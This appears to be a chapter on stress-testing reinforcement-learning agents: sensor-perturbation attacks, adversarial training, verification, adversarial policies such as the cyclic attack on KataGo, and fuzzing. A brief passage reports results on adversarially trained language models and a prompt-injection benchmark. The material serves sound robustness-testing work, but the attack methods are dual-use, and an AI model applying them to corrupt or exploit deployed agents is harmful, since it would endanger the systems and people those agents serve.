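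### Repeated steps

The calculation with four sensors is exact only if the gradient stays constant. In a neural network it changes as the readings move, so a change that lowers the lead at first may raise it further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient before each one:

oₖ₊₁ = Π( oₖ + α · sign(∇ₒ L(π, oₖ)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any reading outside the budget back to its edge. PGD usually finds more damaging readings than FGSM, but it needs a gradient calculation for each step.

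### An attacker that learns

FGSM and PGD, as described so far, treat each moment separately. An attacker who plans over a whole day can do more damage. Slightly low readings through the afternoon may do little harm at the time, but they let the room warm up until the evening's surge in load pushes it past 32 °C.

Huan Zhang and colleagues gave this problem its standard form in 2020, as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical description of an environment: its states, actions and rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The state-adversarial version adds an adversary h, which replaces the true state s with a false one inside the budget. The policy acts on the false state, and the environment responds from the true one:

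a ~ π(h(s)), s′ ~ P(s, a), r = R(s, a)

The policy's worst-case return is the lowest that any permitted h can cause.

If the policy no longer learns, finding the best h is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, chooses the false readings as its action, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. The SA-RL attack trains an attacker this way. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, point out that this becomes slow when there are many sensors, because the attacker has to learn a value for each. In the PA-AD attack, the learned part only chooses a harmful action â for the agent to take, and a gradient step then looks for the permitted readings that bring the policy's output closest to â. Against the cooling agent, an SA-RL attacker would have to choose 60 thermometer readings every five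 minutes, while the learned part of PA-AD would have to choose only 20 valve and fan settings.

### How weak attacks mislead

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) ran attacks of different strengths on the same agents, which controlled four simulated robots and had trained with PPO without any defence. The table gives the agents' average returns. MAD searches at each step separately for the false reading that changes the policy's output most. Robust SARSA first learns how good each action is under attack, then uses gradients to push the agent towards bad ones.

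| Attack | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,081 | 4,662 | 5,048 | 5,381 |
| Random noise | 2,923 | 4,628 | 4,463 | 5,329 |
| MAD | 1,763 | 4,507 | 918 | 1,768 |
| Robust SARSA | 756 | 1,062 | 1,049 | 1,097 |
| SA-RL | 79 | 719 | −213 | −1,398 |
| PA-AD | 823 | 336 | −69 | −3,107 |

For Walker2d, a two-legged robot, a tester who stopped after MAD would have reported a loss of about 3%, but PA-AD caused a 93% loss with the same budget. No single attack can replace the others, since SA-RL did far more damage than PA-AD on Hopper but less on Walker2d.

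A learned attacker can also be weak because its training went badly, and then the agent looks robust. Andam and colleagues trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of training settings against each of six defended agents. The most damaging 5% of combinations overlapped little between agents, so settings that work well against one agent do not reliably work well against another. In their main comparison they used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, where earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. For six training methods on one simulated robot, this took about 8,300 processor-hours. A random search over 56 settings that took less compute came close to the strongest attacks from one full search but did not beat them.

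The choice of summary statistic can also change which agent ranks first. When Andam and colleagues ranked five agents by mean or median return over all attackers, first place went to an agent whose return some attackers had reduced to almost nothing. Ranking by the minimum, or by the CVaR taken over attackers instead of episodes, put a steadier agent first. The worst results matter because a real intruder would keep only the attacker that worked.

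### Attacks that no agent could survive

An attack can also be too strong to be informative. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an agent can lose nearly all its information for a while and still recover, but an agent blinded on the bridge can't get across, however well it was trained. If the bridge is the only way to the goal, every agent fails and the test can't show which is better. The attack is a fair test if there is also a slightly longer way round, because a good agent should take it.

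Their reward-preserving attacks limit the damage, instead of only limiting the change to the readings. For each state and action, an attack has to leave at least this much within reach of the best policy adapted to it:

Q_attack ≥ Q_worst + α · (Q_nominal − Q_worst)

Q_nominal is the best achievable return without an attack, and Q_worst is the best achievable return under the strongest attack. α is the fraction of the gap between them that the agent must retain, and is unrelated to the step size in PGD.

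For the cooled room, a natural choice for Q_worst is the return of a controller that ignores the thermometers and always cools at full power. False readings can't affect this controller, but it wastes electricity. Suppose that it returns −40 a day (an invented number) and that the best policy without an attack returns 144. With α = 0.5, an attack is admissible if some policy could still reach −40 + 0.5 × 184 = 52. If the budget is so large that no policy beats full power, a poor score is evidence that the operator needs better-protected thermometers, or a rule that switches to full cooling when the readings look suspicious, rather than evidence against the agent's training.

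Schott and colleagues designed these attacks for training, where an agent learns nothing from an impossible task. They have to estimate the Q values with neural networks. A tester can make a rougher check by training one policy specifically against the attack and seeing whether it does better than the agent under test.

### What RoAd-RL measured

In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) built a library for running attacks and defences in every combination. They trained six agents with three algorithms on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. They tested each agent without an attack and under each of three attacks, FGSM, PGD and JSMA (which alters only the most influential readings). They repeated each of these tests with no defence and with each of seven defences, giving 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations. They ran each configuration for 120 episodes at each of five budgets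 from 0 to 0.05, or 115,200 episodes in all.

The score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area without attack or defence, so a score of 1 means no loss. Here are some of the results for the lander, where DQN chooses among a few discrete actions and SAC sets the thrusters continuously.

| Agent | Attack | No defence | Averaging of recent readings | Rounding of readings | Attack detector |
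|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.547 | −2.018 |
| DQN | PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −2.019 |
| SAC | FGSM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.387 | −0.633 |
| SAC | PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.634 |

Two of the defences here did more harm than the attacks. The detector replaces readings it flags as suspicious with the last one it accepted. Scores with the detector hardly differ between attacks, which suggests that the detector itself caused the losses. Averaging the last three readings helped the lander, but on the motorway it cut the SAC agent's score from 1.00 to 0.54, although the attacks alone had not lowered it. A defence therefore needs testing under nominal conditions before it is tested under attack.

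Some of the high scores are also misleading. A PPO agent on the lander scored between 1.28 and 1.47 under attack, and Mohan and colleagues explain that it had learned the task so badly that disturbances sometimes helped. Another PPO agent, on the motorway, scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and defence they report, as one would expect from a policy that does the same thing whatever it observes.

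PGD did less harm than FGSM to the DQN agent, although it should be the stronger attack. Mohan and colleagues conclude that one step was enough to change this agent's decisions. The settings may also have contributed, because their PGD takes ten steps of ε/10. It changes a reading by the full budget of ε only if all ten steps go in the same direction, whereas FGSM always uses the full budget. When a weaker attack does more harm than PGD, a tester should first try PGD with larger steps.

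The experiment leaves out the strongest attackers. It includes no learned attacks, and its gradient attacks are computed from the policy alone, without the defence. An attacker who knew about the averaging could include it in the calculation, so the scores with a defence are optimistic for a white-box threat model. The DQN and SAC rows are not directly comparable, because the budget limits the change to each reading for DQN, which has discrete actions, and the Euclidean length of the whole change for SAC, which has continuous ones.

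### Training against attacks, and its cost

In adversarial training, the agent learns from episodes in which an attacker corrupts its observations. Developers can alternate between improving the attacker against the current policy and improving the policy against the new attacker. Another family of methods takes less compute because it leaves the episodes unchanged and instead adds a penalty to the training objective. The penalty grows with how much the policy's output could change under corruption within the budget, and its weight sets the balance between robustness and ordinary performance.

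Adversarial training can help a great deal. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* shows a single episode under an FGSM attack with a budget of 0.20. Only one of four agents reached its goal with ordinary training, while all four did with adversarial training.

Training an agent to withstand attacks can lower its returns when nobody attacks. Li and colleagues compared ordinary PPO with training against the strongest adversary they could compute. Without an attack, the robust agents' returns were lower by 32% on Hopper, by more than half on Walker2d, by 68% on Ant and by 72% on HalfCheetah. Under the worst attack, the robust agents did better than the ordinary ones. On Ant, the robust agent earned 1,648 and the ordinary one −3,107.

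Whether robustness is worth a lower return on ordinary days depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a robust version of the cooling agent returns 100 on an ordinary day and 90 under attack, while the original returns 144 on an ordinary day and −1,008 under attack. The robust version has the higher average only if attacks come on more than about 4% of days. An operator who treats any overheated day as a failure would choose the robust version even if attacks were much rarer.

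Li and colleagues argue that making an agent robust need not lower its performance when there is no attack. If the permitted false readings never change which action is best, then in theory one policy is optimal both with and without an attack. Training fails to find this policy because a very strong adversary lowers the scores of most intermediate policies, so learning gets stuck at a cautious one. They instead use a milder adversary, which looks for the readings that most change the policy's output rather than those that do the most damage over the episode. Combined with ordinary training, this produced agents that earned 5,024 on Ant without an attack and 2,825 under the worst attack. The score without an attack is much closer to the ordinary agent's 5,381, but an attacker could still take away 44% of the return.

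### Resistance to one attack is not resistance to another

Agents often learn to withstand the particular attack they trained against. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) describes agents that keep an electricity network's voltage within limits by switching equipment. The agent trained against FGSM failed to compensate under the stronger PGD attack. The agent trained against PGD kept voltage violations down under FGSM, but it switched equipment about 40% more often per step, which would increase wear in a real network.

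The strength of the attacks used in training matters as well as their type. Schott and colleagues trained HalfCheetah agents against one attack, each at a fixed budget, and each agent did well near its training budget but poorly at much smaller or larger ones. Agents trained with randomly drawn budgets were protected over a wider range. Agents trained on the paper's reward-preserving attacks, with α = 0.6, did better still, both with and without an attack, but this result comes from one robot and only three training runs per setting.

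Andam and colleagues found the same weakness with learned attackers. The return of Walker2d agents trained against PA-AD attackers fell from 5,781 to 3,737 under the worst new PA-AD attacker, and to 1,624 under Robust SARSA. Training did not always protect agents even against new attackers of the same kind. The return of HalfCheetah agents trained against SA-RL attackers fell from 5,401 to 343 under new SA-RL attackers.

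Using a particular training method does not guarantee a robust agent either. At the same budget on HalfCheetah, Li and colleagues measured a worst-case return of 1,327 for RADIAL and 2,270 for WocaR. Andam and colleagues found the reverse order, with 4,028 for RADIAL and −89 for WocaR. They had rewritten the methods, removed an extra penalty that earlier work had added to some of them, and used many more attackers. Published scores can help a developer choose what to try, but the operator has to attack the agent that will run the room.

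Training an agent to resist attacks can make it more fragile in other ways. Korkmaz took Atari agents trained to withstand small changes to each pixel and altered the whole picture instead. Brightening it by 3 to 20 units made the robust agent's performance collapse but barely affected an ordinary agent. In the game BankHeist, however, blurring reduced an ordinary agent's score by 98% and that of one of the two robust agents by less than 1%. Testers therefore need to repeat the previous section's shift tests after adversarial training. Wang and Liu likewise report that existing robust-training methods may not suit their threat model, in which the attacker moves objects and does not tamper with the sensors.

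### What formal verification can guarantee

Every attack in this section searches for harmful inputs, and a search can miss them. Formal verification instead tries to prove that none exist. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes how a verifier checks whether any input x meets a condition P and leads the network to an output that meets a condition Q. P describes the inputs of interest, such as everything within ε of a given reading, and Q describes the forbidden behaviour. If no such x exists, the network is safe for all inputs that meet P; otherwise, a complete verifier supplies an example.

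The controller with four sensors shows how a proof can work. With a budget of 0.1, the preferred action's lead can fall by at most 1.1 × 0.1 = 0.11. That leaves a lead of at least 0.09, so no permitted change can reverse the choice. The proof is short because the example assumes a constant gradient. For a real network, one method is interval propagation, which starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of every neuron, layer by layer.

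The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both pass on the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two as independent and gives −1 to 1. If the verifier splits the input range in half and handles each half separately, the result narrows to between −0.5 and 0.5. Repeated splitting can settle most cases, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Splitting the range of each of 60 thermometers once gives about 10¹⁸ combinations, so practical verifiers have to choose carefully where to split.

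Scale is the main limit. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. The basic networks in Corsi and colleagues' study were small. Those for a grid game had 8 inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and those for a robot navigating without a map had 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64.

Even at that size, verification found failures that ordinary testing had missed. Corsi and colleagues ran 25 agents for the grid game through 500 episodes each, about 120,000 actions per agent, without a collision. For every agent, the verifier then found inputs that made it move into an obstacle. When the researchers sampled more inputs close to these, about 1 to 2% led to collisions. The dangerous inputs lay in small regions that the random episodes had never reached.

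A proof about the network covers one decision at a time. Guarantees for a whole episode exist, but they are weak. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the return lost to the strongest attacker is at most

2 · R_max / (1 − γ)² · D

R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, γ is the discount factor, and D, between 0 and 1, is the average amount by which the attacker can change the policy's choice of actions. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is 20,000 × R_max. The return cannot vary by more than 200 × R_max anyway, so the bound is informative only if D is below 0.01. The cooling operator does not discount, so γ = 1 and the formula gives no bound.

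If the network is small enough, the operator could verify a rule about single decisions. For example, the rule might be that whenever the true readings of all the thermometers in front of a cooling unit are above 30 °C, the policy sets that unit's fan to at least 80%, even if an intruder shifts each reading by up to 1 °C. A proof of this rule would hold against FGSM, PGD and every learned attacker that stays within the 1 °C limit. It would not guarantee that the room stays below 32 °C, because that also depends on the physics of the room and on the day's 287 other decisions.

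## Training an opponent to beat the agent

An attacker can also make an agent fail without tampering with its sensors, by taking ordinary, permitted actions in the environment they share. A trading program shares its market with other traders, a self-driving car shares the road with other drivers, and a negotiating agent has to respond to the other side's offers. In the cooling example, suppose a tenant rents a tenth of the servers in the room (an invented figure) and decides when to run jobs on them. The jobs give off heat, so the tenant can affect the room's temperature without access to the thermometers.

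An adversarial policy is trained to make another agent fail by acting in their shared environment. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Gleave and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2020. The basic form of the attack requires no access to the other agent's observations, actions or rewards.

### Turning the agent into part of the environment

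1. Freeze the agent under test.
2. Treat it as part of the environment. From the attacker's side, the agent's responses are then just another way in which the world reacts.
3. Reward the attacker when the agent fails. The tenant's reward could be 1 for a day that meets the operator's failure rule and 0 for any other day. The negative of the agent's own reward would be a worse choice, because the tenant could then score well just by making the room waste electricity.
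4. Allow only actions that a real participant could take. The tenant may start and stop its own jobs but can't switch off a cooling unit.
5. Train the attacker, if necessary against easier versions of the agent first. An attacker that always loses gets the same reward whatever it does, and learns little.
6. Run the finished attacker against the agent in new episodes and count the failures.

In symbols, if the agent chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and the attacker chooses action b, the next state s′ follows

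P′(s′ | s, b) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Only b is left to choose, so this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one learner, as in the learned attacks on observations.

The result is a lower limit on the agent's exploitability, which measures how much better an ideal opponent σ would do against this agent than against a perfect one:

exploitability(π) = max over σ of U(σ, π) − v

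U(σ, π) is the opponent's average result against π, and v is the result it could secure against perfect play. In a game without draws where the players take each side equally often, v is a 50% win rate. If an opponent wins 97% of its games against the agent, the agent's exploitability is therefore at least 47 percentage points.

Gleave's experiments used simulated humanoid robots trained by self-play, meaning games against copies of themselves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) points out that these robots performed below human level. They may therefore have been vulnerable only because they were not very good yet. Testing that explanation required a much stronger agent.

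### The attack on KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it (its liberties), and wins by controlling more of the board. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. The researchers estimated that at 4,096 visits, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

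The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, not KataGo's, because it was meant to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained against steadily stronger opponents, from early versions of KataGo without search to the latest version with 131,072 visits.

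Training the first attacker took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by luring it into passing when the rules gave the attacker more points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that blocked such passes, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They then ran the same training against the repaired KataGo and produced a second attacker that used a completely different method. At 4,096 visits, it won 95.7% of games against the repaired program and 97.3% against the original. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is remarkable against such a strong program.

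The repair also introduced a new fault. In some positions passing is the right move, but the new rule forced KataGo to play on and lose stones. Another attacker learned to set up these positions, and it beat the repaired program but lost to the original.

### How the cyclic attack works

The second attacker uses what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic attack. The attacker first places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its last liberties, and captures it. The ring is usually large enough to decide the game.

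A Go expert on the team analysed a typical game. Before move 10, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90%, which was reasonable because the attacker had opened poorly. The attacker started the inner group on move 20 and began the encirclement on move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that even a player with a few months' experience might have found. In most games that the attacker won, KataGo's estimate stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before, and then collapsed. An operator who relied on an agent's confidence would get no useful warning of a failure like this.

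KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network learned a way of counting liberties that works for groups shaped like a branching tree but fails for loops, as *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains. Loops are rare in self-play, so the mistake rarely hurt KataGo's results in training. More search helps but doesn't fix the problem. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits and gave it a billion visits in each, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

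The attacker earned a beginner's rank, about 17 kyu, in more than 2,300 public games of Go. It beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but loses to ordinary amateurs. Testers can look for this pattern to tell an exploit from an opponent that is simply better at the task.

### Other programs and human players

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that the researchers judged superhuman at the settings used. Both rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves.

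People used the method against other programs far more successfully. The team's expert studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program run by someone else. The expert also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more programs.

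In August 2026 the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool, even with nine stones given away (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). In normal play the programs remain extremely strong. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that a month earlier Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone head start.

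Keeping an agent's network secret gives weak protection if similar agents are public, because an attacker can find a weakness in a public agent and try it on the secret one.

### Three defences and new attackers

Tseng and colleagues, a team that shares members with the first, tested three ways of making Go programs robust. They trained new attackers against each defended program, usually starting from an existing attacker.

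In the first defence, which KataGo's developers introduced in December 2022, a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, started from cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, in which the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker. For the third, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. If the convolutional network had caused the trouble with large rings, this change should have fixed it.

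| Defence | New attacker's method | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computing as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Cyclic positions, to May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
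| Nine rounds | Cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, with many stones open to capture | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, although the first two worked well against old ones. KataGo's developers had made the program practically immune to the original attacker, and in the nine rounds each defender soon won more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training against. The defences did make attacks harder. The low-compute attacker in the second-to-last row won only 4% of games once the defender used 4,096 visits.

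The nine rounds also made the program weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the undefended KataGo from 2022 won 66% of games against the resulting version.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This rule almost never matters in normal games. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' post about the study, a KataGo developer reports that changing the rule did not change the network's predictions in these positions.

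The same developer explains why training on examples generalises so poorly. Rings differ in size, in the number of liberties, in whether the group inside is alive, and in many other ways, and the number of combinations is enormous. An attacker finds one or two that work and has no reason to look for more, so the defender learns to handle those and remains weak against the others.

### Measuring robustness by the attacker's effort

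If every defence eventually fails, a plain verdict of "beaten" cannot show which agent is harder to beat. Tseng and colleagues therefore define training-compute robustness, the least computing that anyone needs to train an attacker with a given win rate:

C(π, w) = min over training methods of the computing needed to beat π in at least a share w of games

The attacker is not allowed to use more compute per move than the defender. Let C be the least training compute an attacker needs to win a fraction w of games. Nobody can try every training method, so a successful attack only sets an upper limit on C. Dividing C by the compute used to train the defender gives a relative figure. At w = 50%, this figure can't exceed 100%, because an attacker can always train a copy of the defender and win half the games.

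Between 2022 and May 2024, the computing used to train the attacker rose from 2,223 to 3,671 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor), yet its win rate fell. The attacker's computing still dropped from 10% to 9% of KataGo's, because KataGo's own training grew even faster, from 21,681 GPU-days to 41,511. The percentage alone can therefore make KataGo's extra training look ineffective.

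Whether the tester already has an attacker to start from matters even more. Those 3,671 GPU-days include 3,378 used to train an attacker from 2023. Someone who already had that attacker would have needed only 293 more, or 0.7% of KataGo's total. The transformer's 467% is misleadingly high, because that program had only 563 GPU-days of training and most of its attacker's computing went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the attacker took about 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the defender's computing.

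That attack takes significant resources, but the transformer still fails another of the researchers' tests, human robustness. An agent lacks human robustness if an ordinary competent person, taking over at the right moment, would reliably avoid the failure. A human amateur can defeat the cyclic attacks by capturing the inner group in time.

### Work since 2024

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. The original cyclic attacker beat their conventional network in 70% of games and the combined one in 24%. The combined network was better at reading rings, but the result is weak evidence of robustness because all 720 games began from 24 openings in which a ring was already on the board, and the researchers trained no new attacker against their network. KataGo's developers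 had achieved a much larger improvement against the same attacker, but it did not last.

KataGo began switching its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. The project's announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient. Its ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

Results for language models are similar. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained two models, each jointly with an attacker that wrote harmful prompts. Attacks that adapted to the finished models still succeeded in 7% to 25% of cases, compared with 42% to 62% before training. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, reruns its attack against each defence. The most robust defences restricted where the inputs to a tool call could come from rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

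### Attacking the repaired agent again

After each repair, testers should freeze the new version and train a new attacker against it. The old attacker is useful only for quickly checking that the repair did what its designers intended. One new attacker is not enough. In the nine rounds, the attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did rather poorly, which made their opponents look robust, but the final attacker beat those opponents. Tseng and colleagues started some attackers from the finished cyclic attacker, which saved computation, and others from an early version that did not yet use rings. One of those started from the early version found the gift attack.

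Testers also need a simple opponent for comparison, or they may credit a trained attacker with damage that any disruption would have caused. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning* reports that a cooperating team failed far more often when one member merely acted at random. Wang and colleagues tried several simple opponents against KataGo, including one that played random moves near the edge of the board. None did well once KataGo used at least four visits.

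In an invented example for the cooled room, suppose a first attacker, playing the tenant, trains for 30 GPU-hours and causes failures on 40% of simulated days. The operator retrains the cooling agent, and the old attacker no longer causes any failures. A new attacker trained for 30 GPU-hours causes failures on 5% of days, and one trained for 300 GPU-hours causes them on 35%. A test report that gave only the old attacker's result would make the problem look solved, but the full results show that reaching a similar failure rate now takes about ten times as much training. The report should give the failure rate at each level of effort, along with the attacker's starting point, its access to the agent and the number of training attempts.

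The operator might instead limit how fast a tenant's load can rise. This would remove some of the attacker's options, but a fixed rule can create a new weakness, as KataGo's rule against passing did. The operator would therefore need to train a new attacker to test this defense too.

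## Searching for situations in which the agent fails

An agent can fail just because an episode starts in a situation it handles badly, even with no attacker, opponent or faulty sensor. The shift tests covered conditions the testers had thought of. In a search, a program chooses each new condition using the results of earlier runs. Ruderman and colleagues optimised mazes this way.

A test case in such a search is a configuration, the list of numbers that fixes how an episode starts. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a parking agent whose configurations have 24 numbers, which give the target space, the car's position and the spaces already taken. The paper's simulated humanoid robot needs 47 numbers for its joints. Testers can't try every configuration, because trying just two values for each of the 47 numbers would take about 140 trillion episodes.

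The testers do not intervene once the episode has started. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) explain in *MDPFuzz* that changing the scene partway through can produce an impossible sequence of events. A configuration can still schedule later events, such as a rise in server load at a particular hour.

### What the oracle should look for

The search needs a test oracle to recognise a failure. Testers of image classifiers often look for inconsistency, such as a photograph getting a different label after a slight change. This criterion is too strict for an agent, because an agent can recover from an odd action.

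Pang and colleagues tested how forced steering errors affect a driving agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. They ran the agent 1,000 times for 100 frames each and forced the steering fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. Forcing one frame per run never caused a collision. Forcing a tenth of the frames led to collisions in 2.3% of runs, and forcing half led to collisions in 11.5%. Their oracles therefore check for serious outcomes, such as a collision or a walking robot's head touching the ground. Fuzzing researchers call any such outcome a crash.

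### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to find those that break it. Pang and colleagues adapted it to agents in a tool called MDPFuzz, which needs no access to the agent's network. MDPFuzz keeps a pool of configurations called seeds, which are unrelated to the random-number seeds in earlier sections.

1. Fill the pool. The fuzzer draws random configurations, runs an episode from each and records the return.
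2. Choose a seed, favouring those where a small change makes a large difference to the return.
3. Mutate it by adding a little random noise, and check that the result is still a possible situation.
4. Run an episode from the new configuration.
5. Apply the oracle. If the run failed, save the configuration as a crash.
6. If it did not fail, add the configuration to the pool if its return was lower than its parent's, or if the run passed through unfamiliar states.
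7. Go back to step 2 until the time is up, usually after 12 hours.

The preference in step 2 depends on a seed's energy:

energy = |r − r′| / ‖Δ‖

Here r is the return from the seed, r′ is the return after a small random change, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of that change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warming the cooling system's incoming water by 1 °C lowers the return from 144 to 143 on a spring day and from 120 to 108 on a hot one. The energies are 1 and 12, so the fuzzer picks the hot day 12 times as often as the spring day.

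MDPFuzz judges whether states are unfamiliar by fitting a statistical model to the states of earlier runs, and it looks for new runs to which the model assigns a low probability. However, *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) found that in most cases the fuzzer detected more faults without the model. The model also takes time that the fuzzer could spend running episodes. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026), Lin, Meng and Zheng measured about 553 seconds of analysis per test case for a humanoid robot and switched the model off.

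Steps 2 and 6 also assume that a low return is a sign of approaching failure. In Cart Pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, every successful run earns exactly 500, so the return can't show which successes were narrow. In Lunar Lander, some safe landings from easy starting positions earn low returns and draw the search away from failures. The cooling agent also earns a low return on days with little energy to save, even though the room is in no danger. A better guide is the margin by which the hottest part of the room stayed below the failure limit.

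### Predicting failures before running them

If each episode takes a long time to simulate, the search can use a fast predictor to choose which configurations to simulate. Biagiola and Tonella's tool Indago, described in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023), trains a predictor on the agent's training log, which already records thousands of configurations and whether the agent failed in each. An optimiser then looks for configurations with a high predicted probability of failure, and Indago runs the agent only on those. The failures it found were 77% more diverse than those from an earlier method, which generated a large random set of configurations and picked those judged most likely to cause failure. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) made diversity an explicit second goal of the search.

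Indago's predictor goes straight from a configuration to a probability. DreamTest instead learns a model of how episodes unfold, including how the agent acts, and imagines several episodes for each configuration. The score of one imagined episode is

score = e₁·f₁ + e₂·f₂ + … + e_T·f_T

where eₜ is the probability that the episode ends at step t and fₜ is the predicted probability that such an ending is a failure. If a parking attempt has a 30% chance of ending at step 20, probably in a collision (f = 0.9), and otherwise ends at step 40, probably well (f = 0.1), its score is 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. The average over the imagined episodes guides the search.

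Xu and colleagues gave each method 50 simulator runs. The best searches using ten DreamTest models together found an average of 14.5 new failures for the parking agent, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for a self-driving car. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Random testing found 0.5 for the parking agent.

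The team also corrected two mistakes in earlier evaluations. Training logs record failures of an unfinished agent, which the final agent may not repeat. When the researchers reran about 4,500 logged parking configurations with the final agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures, which lowered the failure rate from 2.6% to 1.4%. Some searches also start from known failures and may return them unchanged, so the team counted only configurations that the log did not list as failures. A configuration that differs only slightly from a known failure would still count as new, so the researchers also grouped the failures by how the runs unfolded. DreamTest still covered the most groups at almost every level of detail.

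### Metamorphic tests

Sometimes nobody can say what the right result of a run would be. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) describes two ways around it. In differential testing, the testers give the same input to two programs that ought to produce the same answer, and look for a bug wherever the answers differ. Metamorphic testing compares two related runs of the same program. It relies on a rule of the form

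if x and y are related in way A, then the results P(x) and P(y) must be related in way B.

Gross and colleagues applied such a rule to Cart Pole, requiring an agent that can balance a pole from a steep starting angle to also balance one that starts closer to upright. The agent broke the rule in more than 100 cases. They ran the tests with Gimitest, their open-source tool, which wraps the two standard simulator functions that start an episode and carry out an action. Testers can use it to set starting states, alter readings and log each step. It does not yet run tests in parallel, and the team has not studied it with external simulators such as CARLA.

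The cooling agent's existing oracle detects overheating but not wasted electricity. The operator can simulate the same day twice, the second time with 10% less heat from the servers. In the second run, the room should stay within its limits if it did so in the first, and the cooling should not use noticeably more electricity. Noticeably higher electricity use would reveal a fault that checking the 32 °C limit could not.

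*Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) found a similar pattern in a sample of 192 failures. Checks on the final goal mainly caught unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order, while metamorphic tests caught more problems with how the robot moved and handled objects.

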